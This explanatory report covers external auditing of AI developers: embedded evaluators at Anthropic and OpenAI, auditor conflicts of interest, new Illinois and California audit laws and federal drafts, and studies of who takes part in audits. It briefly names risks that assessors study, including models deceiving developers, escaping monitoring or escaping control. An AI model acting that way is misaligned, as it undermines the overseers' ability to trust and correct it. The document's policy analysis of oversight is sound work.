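Evaluators rely on developers more for access than for money. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, according to its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it free use of their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, but Anthropic can end METR's access.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This objection is hard to answer while the arrangement is voluntary. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledges that its wish to keep good relations with the companies affected its process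 and some of its judgements.

Gyges also argues that METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre it shares with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw. Working inside the company could make the problem worse. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving auditors desks among the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

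METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against capture, though a single disagreement about a threshold that might have been crossed months earlier did the company little harm. A harder test would be a finding that gave Anthropic reason to delay an important release.

Payment is a bigger issue for commercial evaluators. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is very large and has many other clients, but it earns part of its revenue by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

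The companies have some reason to be cautious about access, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded assessors also depend on employees' willingness to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, five weeks before it announced its pilots, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press covered the dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

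OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

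Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing what an outside assessment requires. It's unclear from the public evidence whether that happened here. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more reluctant to speak. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. A list of approved contacts gives some protection to employees who follow it, but it also lets the company decide whom an assessor hears from first.

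### Who the assessors are, and which risks they study

Most of the assessors are specialists in AI or in a high-risk field such as virology or computer security. They work for nonprofits like METR and Transluce, small research companies like Goodfire, a global consultancy, or governments. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. A team of six could hardly meet that standard at a company of Anthropic's size.

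Outside auditors study the risks that match their skills. The embedded assessors at OpenAI study whether models deceive their developers, escape monitoring or learn bad behavior in training, and METR's recent work at Anthropic concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Other outside testers study whether models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. These risks could affect everyone, and few people outside the companies are equipped to study them.

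The published plans for the pilots barely cover harms to particular groups, such as unequal treatment of job applicants, breaches of privacy or damage to users' mental health. OpenAI consults a group of doctors and an expert council on well-being about health, but these advisers don't have the access or publication rights of an assessor. Transluce studies child safety in other research, but its pilot with OpenAI covers the company's tests for model misbehaviour.

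Users of the models have no role in any of these arrangements. To estimate how much a model would help a novice carry out a biological attack, OpenAI asked experts to score how useful the model would be to someone less experienced than themselves.

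## Who may audit frontier developers under the new laws and agreements?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit their embedded assessors. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and California passed two laws on who may do this work. Members of Congress drafted bills that would go further, but none had become law by early December.

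The earliest deadline comes from a voluntary agreement, the White House accord of September 2026. Under its timetable, which was set in December, six companies are to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The timetable has no date for finishing the work, so a company could comply by signing a contract on the day of the deadline and still have no findings a year later.

### Illinois: a yearly check on the company's own plan

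Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and earn over $500 million a year. From January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a frontier AI framework. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the act, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that no human oversees, or a model escaping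 its developer's control.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework. For example, if a company promises to hold back any model that can answer more than 80% of a set of questions about making a pathogen, the auditor can check whether the company ran the test and kept to the limit. The law does not require the auditor to say whether 80% is recklessly high. The company chooses its own limits, but it must explain how it sets them and may not mislead the public about the risks.

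Early drafts of the Illinois bill said little about who could be an auditor. Capitol News Illinois reported that the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained in a hearing that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from doing the job. Legislators then added a requirement of "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that has worked with such experts could qualify, and no state body has to approve it first. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the later amendments also addressed concerns from Anthropic, one of the companies that auditors will examine.

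The ban on financial ties is also loose, because the Illinois law does not define "financial interest". The law leaves unclear, for example, whether Accenture's plan to invest alongside Anthropic in evaluation capacity would disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic.

Auditors are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes. The law does not mention interviews with employees or tests of the models, so an auditor who wants either will have to argue that "materials" covers them. The company may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may forbid them to take notes or make copies. These restrictions protect real secrets but make it hard for auditors to show later how they reached a conclusion.

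Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, with a reason for each redaction. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general. A bad report carries no penalty in itself, but a company that broke its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The company is paying for a report that the attorney general could use against it, which gives it a reason to pick a lenient auditor. The fine may be a weak incentive, since $1 million is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, but bad publicity could cost more.

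The Illinois law determines which developers it covers by their revenue and computing power. In this respect it improves on New York City's rules for hiring software, under which employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit, based on how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Large developers must also register with Illinois from 2027, and the state will publish the list, so anyone can notice if a listed company posts no audit.

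### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813 (text on GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending those that do poor work or have serious conflicts of interest. An IVO may take market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the fees do not depend on the result.

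SB 813 explicitly allows companies to build and sell AI in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit. CIO Dive reports that the bill's sponsor, Jerry McNerney, thinks AI needs more oversight as the public learns of its risks, but his bill provides only for a list of approved assessors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that she sees the two laws as a first step towards audit requirements and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

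From January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or carrying out a "covered" audit without registering with the state. The law, reproduced on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. It applies to audits of any AI system, so auditors of hiring software may have to register as well as auditors of frontier models. An outside test of a model's capabilities that has no bearing on legal compliance is probably not covered.

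To register, an auditor must pay a fee and submit a description of up to 500 words, a list of the laws it works under and an account of its methods. Registration is considerably weaker than accreditation, because there is no examination and the state must post a notice that it does not endorse anyone on the register.

The rules of conduct are stricter than those in Illinois. Auditors may not assess their own work or discuss a job with the company during the audit. The audit team may not include anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a responsible role in the matter under audit as an employee of the company. Legislators dropped a provision in an earlier version that would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead, and complaints about them go to the state accountancy board.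 This exemption avoids duplicate rules but makes it easier for accounting firms to enter the market than for small AI research groups.

A registered auditor must tell the company which evidence it could not get and which matters within the scope it did not assess. Neither California law requires the company to publish any of this.

### The federal drafts

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated the first of the federal drafts, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, in June 2026. Under the draft, IVOs would check both whether a developer obeyed the law and whether its safeguards were good enough. According to DLA Piper, the federal government would license the IVOs and large developers would hire them. The draft's section on the "federalization" of state laws about developing AI models could have displaced the Illinois audits.

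The July 22 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates compliance audits from continuous assessment. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. The terms are nearly the same as in Illinois, except that the auditor would also get access to staff and systems. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed IVO to assess it continuously and report at least every six months.

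The IVO would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the draft defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its risks. Suppose an IVO estimates that a model will bring $30 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model is acceptable. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model is not acceptable. Nobody knows how to measure such a probability to within a few percentage points. The draft also leaves open whether a dollar of benefit to the company's customers should offset a dollar of risk to everyone else. Auditors in Illinois don't have to answer these questions, so their job is easier, but their audits are less useful.

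The IVO would send each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. The company would have 14 days to say what it would do about any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether that was enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the company to suspend the model, even if it was used only internally. Later regulations would set when the company must act on lesser problems. Fines for breaking the reporting rules could reach $1 million a day.

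Trahan has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act. It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but it would not set binding federal safety standards, according to the news site Transformer (*The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Unlike the June draft, it would leave stronger state laws in place. A rival discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

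| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | a competent outsider with experience of using frontier safety experts | IVOs that the state designates; registered auditors for covered audits | a competent outsider for compliance; a federally licensed IVO for the largest developers |
| Who chooses | the developer | the client, if it wants an audit | the developer |
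| What they audit, and how often | compliance, every year | no audit required | compliance, every year; adequacy of safeguards, at least every six months |
| Who sees the report | the public and the state, with redactions | the company | the public, with redactions; federal officials can see an IVO's full report |
| After a bad result | a possible fine if the developer broke its framework | no set consequence; an audit may count as evidence in court | a plan to fix the problem; an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
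| What the public can do | report safety incidents | report misconduct by auditors | report safety incidents |

Other states are considering variations. A bill in the New York State Senate would require developers to hire a verifier every year, and the verifier would also point out where the developers' frameworks need more detail. A bill in the Ohio Legislature would have the attorney general license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI applications as well as models. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would work.

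### Private verifiers or government inspectors?

Under both the Illinois law and the July FRONTIER Act, the developer picks its auditor. Raji and colleagues advised against this because auditors who compete for clients tend to become lenient.

The FRONTIER Act includes some safeguards against lenient audits. An IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and the government could order a second assessment to check its findings. The IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved unsafe, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act. Catastrophes are rare, though, so a careless IVO might approve unsafe models for years without being caught. Second assessments would catch it much sooner if the government had the staff to order them often.

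Government evaluators, such as those proposed in the SAFE AI Act, would not depend on a developer's fees, and a developer could not replace them with friendlier ones. But they would depend on politicians, as the federal testing institute already does. They would also take longer to begin work than private evaluators, who can start as soon as a company lets them in. Congress has not yet passed the draft act, and Transformer reports that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

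Public and private auditing can be combined. The July bill comes closest to American financial auditing, in which a public board inspects private audit firms. Illinois also uses private auditors but has no body to inspect them.

### Who is protected from lawsuits?

Under an early version of SB 813, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed this provision as they rewrote the bill, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

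The presumption would have given developers a much stronger reason to seek certification than the final law does. But it would also have encouraged them to look for the most lenient certifier, and a victim without access to the company's records would have struggled to prove carelessness. Dropping the presumption was probably right while nobody knows how reliable the certificates will be.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed verifier (IVO) over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries that resulted from the IVO's wilful misconduct. Even then, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules would not be liable. If a cyberattack destroyed $2 billion of property but injured nobody, the owners would have no claim against the IVO.

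Some protection may be justified, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt any verifier, and few organisations would take the work on those terms. The bill's immunity covers only the IVO, so victims could still sue the developer under other laws, which partly answers Brundage and colleagues' warning against leaving nobody liable. But a cap on damages instead would have given verifiers more reason to be careful. The SAFE AI Act would add pressure on developers by making them liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

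### Too few auditors, and nothing to audit against

The new deadlines will make several companies compete at once for outside evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people do this work full-time. Companies need auditors this month under the White House accord and in January 2028 under Illinois law. California's criteria for IVOs are also due in January 2028, and its register of auditors may not open until a year later, so the first Illinois audits will probably go ahead without the help of the criteria or the register.

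The FRONTIER Act takes the shortage of auditors into account. The largest developers would have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the government licensed the first one with room for a client. An IVO could subcontract parts of an audit to specialists, which might let a small research group contribute without running a whole audit. A government watchdog would report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were.

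Audit standards are even scarcer. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an early version of AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's work, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a register without them would lead to poor audits and create distrust. The Business Software Alliance (2025) also opposed the bill. Both represent businesses that might have to pay for audits, but Bennett's point is sound. Under the final AB 1405, auditors must follow recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which allows for the possibility that there may not be any.

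The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that business could not function without audited financial statements. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules that took decades to write, while frontier auditors mostly have the developer's own framework. But standards for a new kind of audit rarely appear before anyone has tried one, and a register at least lets people see who is doing the audits. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported AB 1405 and SB 813 as a pair.

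SB 813 might have filled the gap, since one version would have had a state commission write standards for assessing AI systems. Under the final law, the agency only has to consider standards that others have written, and each IVO proposes its own tests and measures. Competing methods may well improve faster than official ones, but a developer could pick the test it expects to pass if it can choose among them.

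### What the public can do

Members of the public can report a safety incident to the state under the Illinois law, or to the Commerce Department under the July FRONTIER Act. Officials must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. Neither measure requires auditors to speak to users or to anyone a model has harmed. In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue over a missing audit.

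The definition of catastrophic risk further limits the public's role. If a chatbot seriously harmed a thousand people in separate incidents, the harm would not meet the Illinois definition, even if the complaints were well documented.

In California, anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. But a person would need to know what the auditor did to make a complaint, and only the company receives the audit report. SB 813 provides for outside input earlier, when the agency decides what to expect of IVOs. The working groups that advise it must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. The agency may consult others "as appropriate", including consumer groups, unions and civil society organisations, but they are not guaranteed a seat.

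## Who takes part in AI audits today?

The laws in the last section mostly let auditors decide whom to talk to, and nobody keeps a full record of AI audits or the people involved in them. So the evidence on who takes part comes from reviews of published papers and surveys of people who audit or build AI systems.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) gives the most detailed recent count. It reviews documents on "system integration audits", which examine how the parts of an AI system work together and how the system fits in with the people and software around it. In a hospital, for example, such an audit might check whether patients' records reach a diagnostic model in the right format and how doctors use the model's recommendations when they decide whom to treat first.

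In November 2024, Davis and colleagues searched six academic databases for work on AI audits. Together with 77 documents they already had, this gave them 4,259. They removed duplicates and anything that did not deal with both auditing and integration, then read the remaining 58 and recorded who had a significant part in each audit. The document counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they published.

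| Role | Documents | Share of the 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 27 | 46.6% |
| Auditors | 26 | 44.8% |
| Domain experts | 26 | 44.8% |
| End users | 23 | 39.7% |
| Outside vendors | 15 | 25.9% |
| Policymakers | 10 | 17.2% |
| System operators | 8 | 13.8% |
| Management | 6 | 10.3% |
| Other | 4 | 6.9% |
| AI agents and robots | 3 | 5.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because people in different roles often work on an audit together. Nearly two-thirds of the documents describe a shared audit, involving an average of three roles. Mahajan and colleagues (2020), for example, advise a radiologist and a data scientist to sit together for hours and read every scan on which the AI failed.

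### How to read the percentages

With only 58 documents, small differences mean little. Developers come first in the table by a single document.

The figure for auditors is the share of documents that use the word "auditor", so it looks low even though every audit needs someone to carry it out. Most of these documents give no indication of the auditor's position or qualifications.

The figure for developers combines two activities. Developers may answer an outside auditor's questions, as pymetrics staff did in an audit that is among the 58. Or they may test their own system, which is not an audit under this report's definition because the testers are not independent. Davis and colleagues, who chose not to impose a definition of an audit on the documents, found that nearly 75% of the audits take an internal approach. They warn that when most participants are insiders, "the auditor effectively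 becomes the auditee".

Some of the audits may never have happened, because in 38 of the documents (65.5%) the researchers propose an approach instead of applying an existing method. A proposal can include a trial with real people, but it can also just recommend consulting them. Davis and colleagues do not report how many of the 23 documents with end users are proposals. The number could be anywhere from three to 23, since only 20 documents are not proposals. The percentages therefore partly describe whom researchers think an audit should involve.

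It is also unclear how far the figures apply to other AI audits. Integration audits look at systems in their surroundings, so they probably involve users more often than tests of a model alone. About a third of the documents concern health care, which may help explain the large number of domain experts. Davis and colleagues concede that academic databases may under-represent work by industry and community groups. If community groups involve users more often than academics do, the figure for end users could be too low. The search also predates Illinois's audit law and the decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI to let in embedded assessors.

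### Do end users lead audits or only help?

Davis and colleagues report, with some surprise, that end users take the lead in 39.7% of the documents. They give the same figure for documents in which end users have any significant part. If both figures are right, end users lead the audit whenever they have a significant part in it.

This is hard to believe, and the three examples that Davis and colleagues offer do not all support it. Lam and colleagues (2022) fit the description, since they built a system with which ordinary users can run an audit. But Gordon and colleagues (2023) write about tools that help people double-check AI output they have received, which is closer to proofreading than to auditing. Yang and colleagues (2023) offer a game-theoretic model of how a crowd might audit an algorithm. In an appendix, Davis and colleagues describe only "several" user-led audits and co-audits,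 including cases in which users generated data for the audit. The 39.7% is best read as the share of documents in which end users play some notable part, since the share in which they lead is unknown and probably much smaller.

Decision subjects do not appear in the table. The end user of a diagnostic model is usually a doctor, so an audit could involve end users without anyone speaking to a patient. Some decision subjects were probably counted under another category. Calacci and Pentland (2022), for instance, designed tools for workers to audit the algorithms that manage them, and their paper is among the 58. It's unclear whether Davis and colleagues counted those workers as end users, as "other" or not at all.

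Earlier reviews provide even less information about who takes part. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022, but sorted them by what the auditors examined, not by who took part. Some of these studies did include affected people. In one, researchers held workshops on child welfare algorithms with front-line staff and affected families.

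*Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024) reviewed research published before March 2022 and listed the main stakeholders of AI audits, including developers, researchers, auditors, regulators, users of AI systems and the wider public. Laine and colleagues were asking what each group could learn from the research, so a stakeholder in their sense need not take part in an audit. For example, a member of the public who reads about an audit and becomes more aware of a risk is a stakeholder.

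### What auditors said about their own work

The most useful survey asking auditors whom they involve is now five years old. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work was relevant to AI audits. They invited these people to take the survey in September and October 2021 and later advertised it on social media. Of the 152 people who responded, 57 came from the list and 95 from the advertising. Only 56 had personally worked on an audit. The researchers also held ten interviews with leading figures in the field.

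Of the 46 auditors who answered a survey question about involving other people, 19 (41%) said that involving those most at risk of harm was critical. But when asked for links to their methods, only two auditors provided documents with evidence that they had involved such people.

More than two of the 46 auditors may have involved affected people, since only seven linked to any documentation of their audits. Several explained that they had promised their clients confidentiality. The two are probably among those seven, in which case more than a quarter of the auditors who showed their methods could also show that they had involved affected people, but seven is too few to generalise from. The 41% does not measure practice either, because an auditor can call something critical without having the time or money to do it.

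Lack of access may be part of the problem. Of 43 auditors who answered a question about unmet needs, 15 said they lacked access to people who had used or would use the system in the real world, compared with 10 who said they lacked access to the people who built or deployed it. Eighteen said they lacked access to reports of harm. The 28 auditors who didn't report lacking access to users may have had it, or may not have wanted it.

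The interviews suggest other explanations. Frida Polli, then chief executive of pymetrics, said of people who wanted to report a problem: "You can absolutely send us feedback. But we don't solicit information." An internal audit lead at a social media company had seen many sticky-note workshops lead to a couple of product tweaks, but never to a change in the model, code or data. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group, thought a public meeting was not enough and that auditors had to travel to people and spend time with them. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing firm Parity, said auditors couldn't really understand harms without interviewing users.

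The researchers acknowledge that their recommendation to involve the people most at risk would be difficult and expensive to carry out. They describe two of their six proposals as more controversial among people who work on audits: this one and a proposal to evaluate and perhaps accredit auditors.

The survey researchers focused on professional auditors and did not systematically look for people who carry out community-based or participatory audits, so they may have missed some of the auditors most likely to involve affected people. Thirty-four of the 56 auditors were in the United States, while Africa, Asia and South America had one each. The researchers did not ask about auditors' demographic backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the auditors resembled the people most at risk from the systems they examined.

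### Whom the tools are for

Auditors who want to involve affected people will find few tools for doing so. Between August 2022 and September 2023, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues catalogued 390 tools for AI audits, including software, checklists and written guides, for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024). They also interviewed 35 people who carried out audits or built tools for them. The interviewees worked at 24 organisations in North America and Europe, including technology companies, government agencies, universities, civil society groups and newsrooms.

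Most of the tools help auditors set standards (184 tools) or measure how a system performs (116). The standards tools include 75 statements of principle and 41 checklists or similar aids, but only six methods for setting standards together with affected groups, such as Microsoft's Community Jury. Another 43 tools help auditors identify which harms to look for, some by collecting reports from the public. Thirteen support campaigning after an audit, and two help present results to a wider audience.

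A job applicant rejected by a hiring program could probably find somewhere to report it, but would have much more trouble finding a tool to help her decide how much bias is too much. Of the audit tools, 77.9% are free and open source, so price is not the main obstacle. But outside the standards category, most tools in each category involve code or data, so a tenants' group could download one and have nobody who could run it. Even a government auditor told the researchers that combining open-source tools takes expertise in what to look for.

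Ojewale and colleagues found that auditors generally understood the value of involving affected people but struggled to do it. Some worried about "participation washing", in which an organisation uses unpaid or token participants to make its work look inclusive. They wanted participants to be paid fairly. One university auditor preferred long-term observation that would inform changes, sometimes large ones, in how people use audit results.

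These findings help explain why participation might be rare, but they do not measure how rare it is. Some audit work, such as telephoning a tenant, needs no special tool, and a tool in a catalogue may have no users. Ojewale and colleagues found their 35 interviewees through their professional networks and by referral, so the group may not be typical. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a later workshop abstract, reports over 400 tools but still relies on interviews with 35 practitioners.

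### Evidence from the development of AI

None of these studies separates people who use a system from people who are affected by it but don't use it. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) makes that distinction, though it covers development rather than audits. The researchers surveyed 130 people who said they worked on AI and interviewed ten of them. Most answers concerned one particular system the person had worked on, which made it harder to reply with general good intentions. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and used screening questions to exclude people without AI experience.

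End users took part in development in 58% of cases, and domain experts in 23%. While 32% of respondents said the system affected people who didn't use it, only 11% said their team had involved such people. For the general public, 28% said the system affected them and 4% said their team had involved them.

In a sample of 130, that means about 42 people worked on systems that affected non-users, and about 14 worked in teams that had involved non-users. Even if all 14 were among the 42, two-thirds of the teams that knew their system affected non-users had not involved them. By the same reasoning, at least six in seven teams whose systems affected the public had not involved the public.

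Kallina and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that expectations made no difference, because so few teams involved non-users. If seven of the 42 teams that expected to affect non-users had involved them, and seven of the other 88, the rates would be 17% and 8%, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in such a small sample. The large gap between the 32% of teams that expected to affect non-users and the 11% that involved them is better evidence that teams often leave affected people out.

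The reasons for involving people were mostly commercial. Respondents most often wanted to understand people's needs (58%), and only 11% wanted to give some control to the people the system affected. Developers, senior executives and lawyers usually decided whom to involve. Those who took part often came in late, to try a prototype or test how easy the product was to use. None of the ten interviewees described a project whose purpose users or affected people had helped choose. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but said the managers cared only about the company's reputation.

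Auditors might do better than developers because finding harm is part of their job, or worse because they can often finish an audit without meeting an end user, whereas developers need end users to sell a product. The 58% for end users is therefore weak evidence about audits. The low figure for affected non-users probably applies better, at least to audits that a company commissions, because neither the company nor the auditor earns anything by talking to non-customers.

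### Comparing the studies

These percentages measure different things. Davis and colleagues counted documents, the 2021 survey counted auditors' opinions, and Kallina and colleagues counted development teams. End users had a part in 39.7% of the documents and 58% of the development projects, but this does not mean that developers involve users more than auditors do, because a document can propose an audit that nobody carries out, whereas most of the development teams described a real system.

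Some of the studies also share authors. Deborah Raji co-wrote the study of tools, the review by Birhane and colleagues, and *Who Audits the Auditors?*. Where these studies agree, it is partly because the same researchers brought similar concerns to them. Davis and colleagues and Kallina and colleagues worked separately from that group, so their results are a better check on its findings.

The studies suggest that work on AI audits regularly includes developers and domain experts, and often includes end users, at least formally. People who are affected by a system but do not use it are the hardest to find, either because auditors leave them out or because researchers don't count them separately. Most of the audits in earlier sections fit this pattern, although ORCAA interviewed job candidates in its audit for HireVue, which shows that a commercial auditor can speak to the people a system affects.

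No study shows what share of completed audits included affected people, or whether that share is rising. The 2021 survey and the 2026 review can't be compared to find a trend, because the researchers asked different questions. In a newer survey, Owotogbe and colleagues asked practitioners to rate 43 requirements, including one on involving "diverse stakeholders", under which an audit should specify who needs to be involved, how often and why. Practitioners' ratings of this requirement don't show whether they follow it. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) has data on 71 people described as auditors, but all of them were students on a single university course, and 40 were undergraduates. The data may be useful for studying how people test AI systems, but it can't show who tests them professionally.

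### What auditors would need to record

Auditors could easily collect much of the missing information, because they already know whom they spoke to. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that reports on AI evaluations describe the evaluators, including their expertise, experience, credentials and social position. Readers could then judge whether the evaluators had the right skills and whose point of view might have been left out.

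To show who else took part, an audit report would need to list decision subjects separately from end users and state at which stage each group took part, what they could decide and whether anyone paid them. It should also mention any finding or change that came from participants, since an auditor can survey hundreds of people and then ignore their answers.

Publishing names could expose people who complain about an employer or a public agency, but publishing the number of people and their roles would usually be enough. Asking auditors whom they consult would add little to the form they must file to join California's register.

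## What do ordinary users find when they audit AI systems?

The least formal audits begin when a user notices something odd. A researcher named Madland posted a picture on Twitter of a video call in which Zoom had erased a Black colleague because it failed to recognise his face. Twitter's cropping algorithm, which chose the part of a picture to show as a preview, then showed only Madland. Other users tried their own test pictures and argued over whether there was a pattern. Twitter said it had tested the algorithm for bias before using it, and *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) describes that test as an internal bias audit.

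*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes up to four phases in user-led audits: someone notices a fault, others spread the word, users form and test hypotheses about what the system is doing, and ideally somebody fixes it. Small business owners went through the early phases when they investigated whether Yelp's review filter treated businesses worse if they didn't advertise on Yelp. Booking.com users did the same after its hotel ratings didn't match their expectations.

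In everyday auditing, users decide what to test, unlike the online workers whom researchers have long hired to do small, assigned audit tasks. Users also encounter the system in situations its developers never tried. One company's team spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software, but learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

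But posts on social media are poor evidence of how often a fault occurs. Suppose a cropping algorithm has no bias, and 1,000 users each test it on a picture of one Black and one white face. It picks the white face for 500 users and the Black face for the other 500. If half of the users who got the white face post their result, but only a tenth of those who got the Black face do, readers will see 250 examples of apparent racism and 50 counterexamples. The Twitter users did post counterexamples, which helps, but nobody selected the posts to be representative. Researchers have therefore tried to combine users' knowledge with more systematic methods.

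### Searching a system from one person's point of view

In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built IndieLabel, a tool that lets a person without technical training search a whole system for faults. They tried it on Perspective API, software that scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers such as The New York Times use Perspective API to send comments to a human moderator, label them or reject them automatically.

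Nobody has time to judge many thousands of comments by hand, so IndieLabel predicts what the user would think of them. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains the steps:

1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the line between toxic and acceptable.
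2. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model of that user's opinions and predicts her ratings for a much larger collection.
3. She chooses a topic, or creates one from a list of words, and sees a chart of where Perspective agrees and disagrees with her predicted ratings.
4. She reads the comments behind the chart, picks examples for a report to the developer and explains what is wrong with them.

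The prediction relies on collaborative filtering, the technique that websites use to recommend films. Perspective's training data includes the scores that individual raters gave, so the tool can compare them with the user's. In its simplest form, the method would find raters who scored the 20 comments much as she did and predict that she would score other comments as they did. If those raters gave another comment an average of 4.5 out of 5 and Perspective treats it as harmless, the comment appears on her chart as a disagreement.

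Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool, and an audit of several topics took them about half an hour. They found problems that experts had already reported and some that experts had largely overlooked. Perspective missed veiled hate that reinforces a stigma. It also too often flagged slurs reclaimed by the groups they once targeted, and comments on sensitive subjects such as race or sexual assault.

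Each audit here uses one person's opinion as the standard. That is reasonable for toxicity, which has no official definition, but a disagreement between Perspective and one user does not prove that Perspective is wrong. Participants also disagreed with each other. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether. A developer still has to decide whose view to follow. The tool may also mispredict its user's opinions, so the last step, reading the actual comments, is important.

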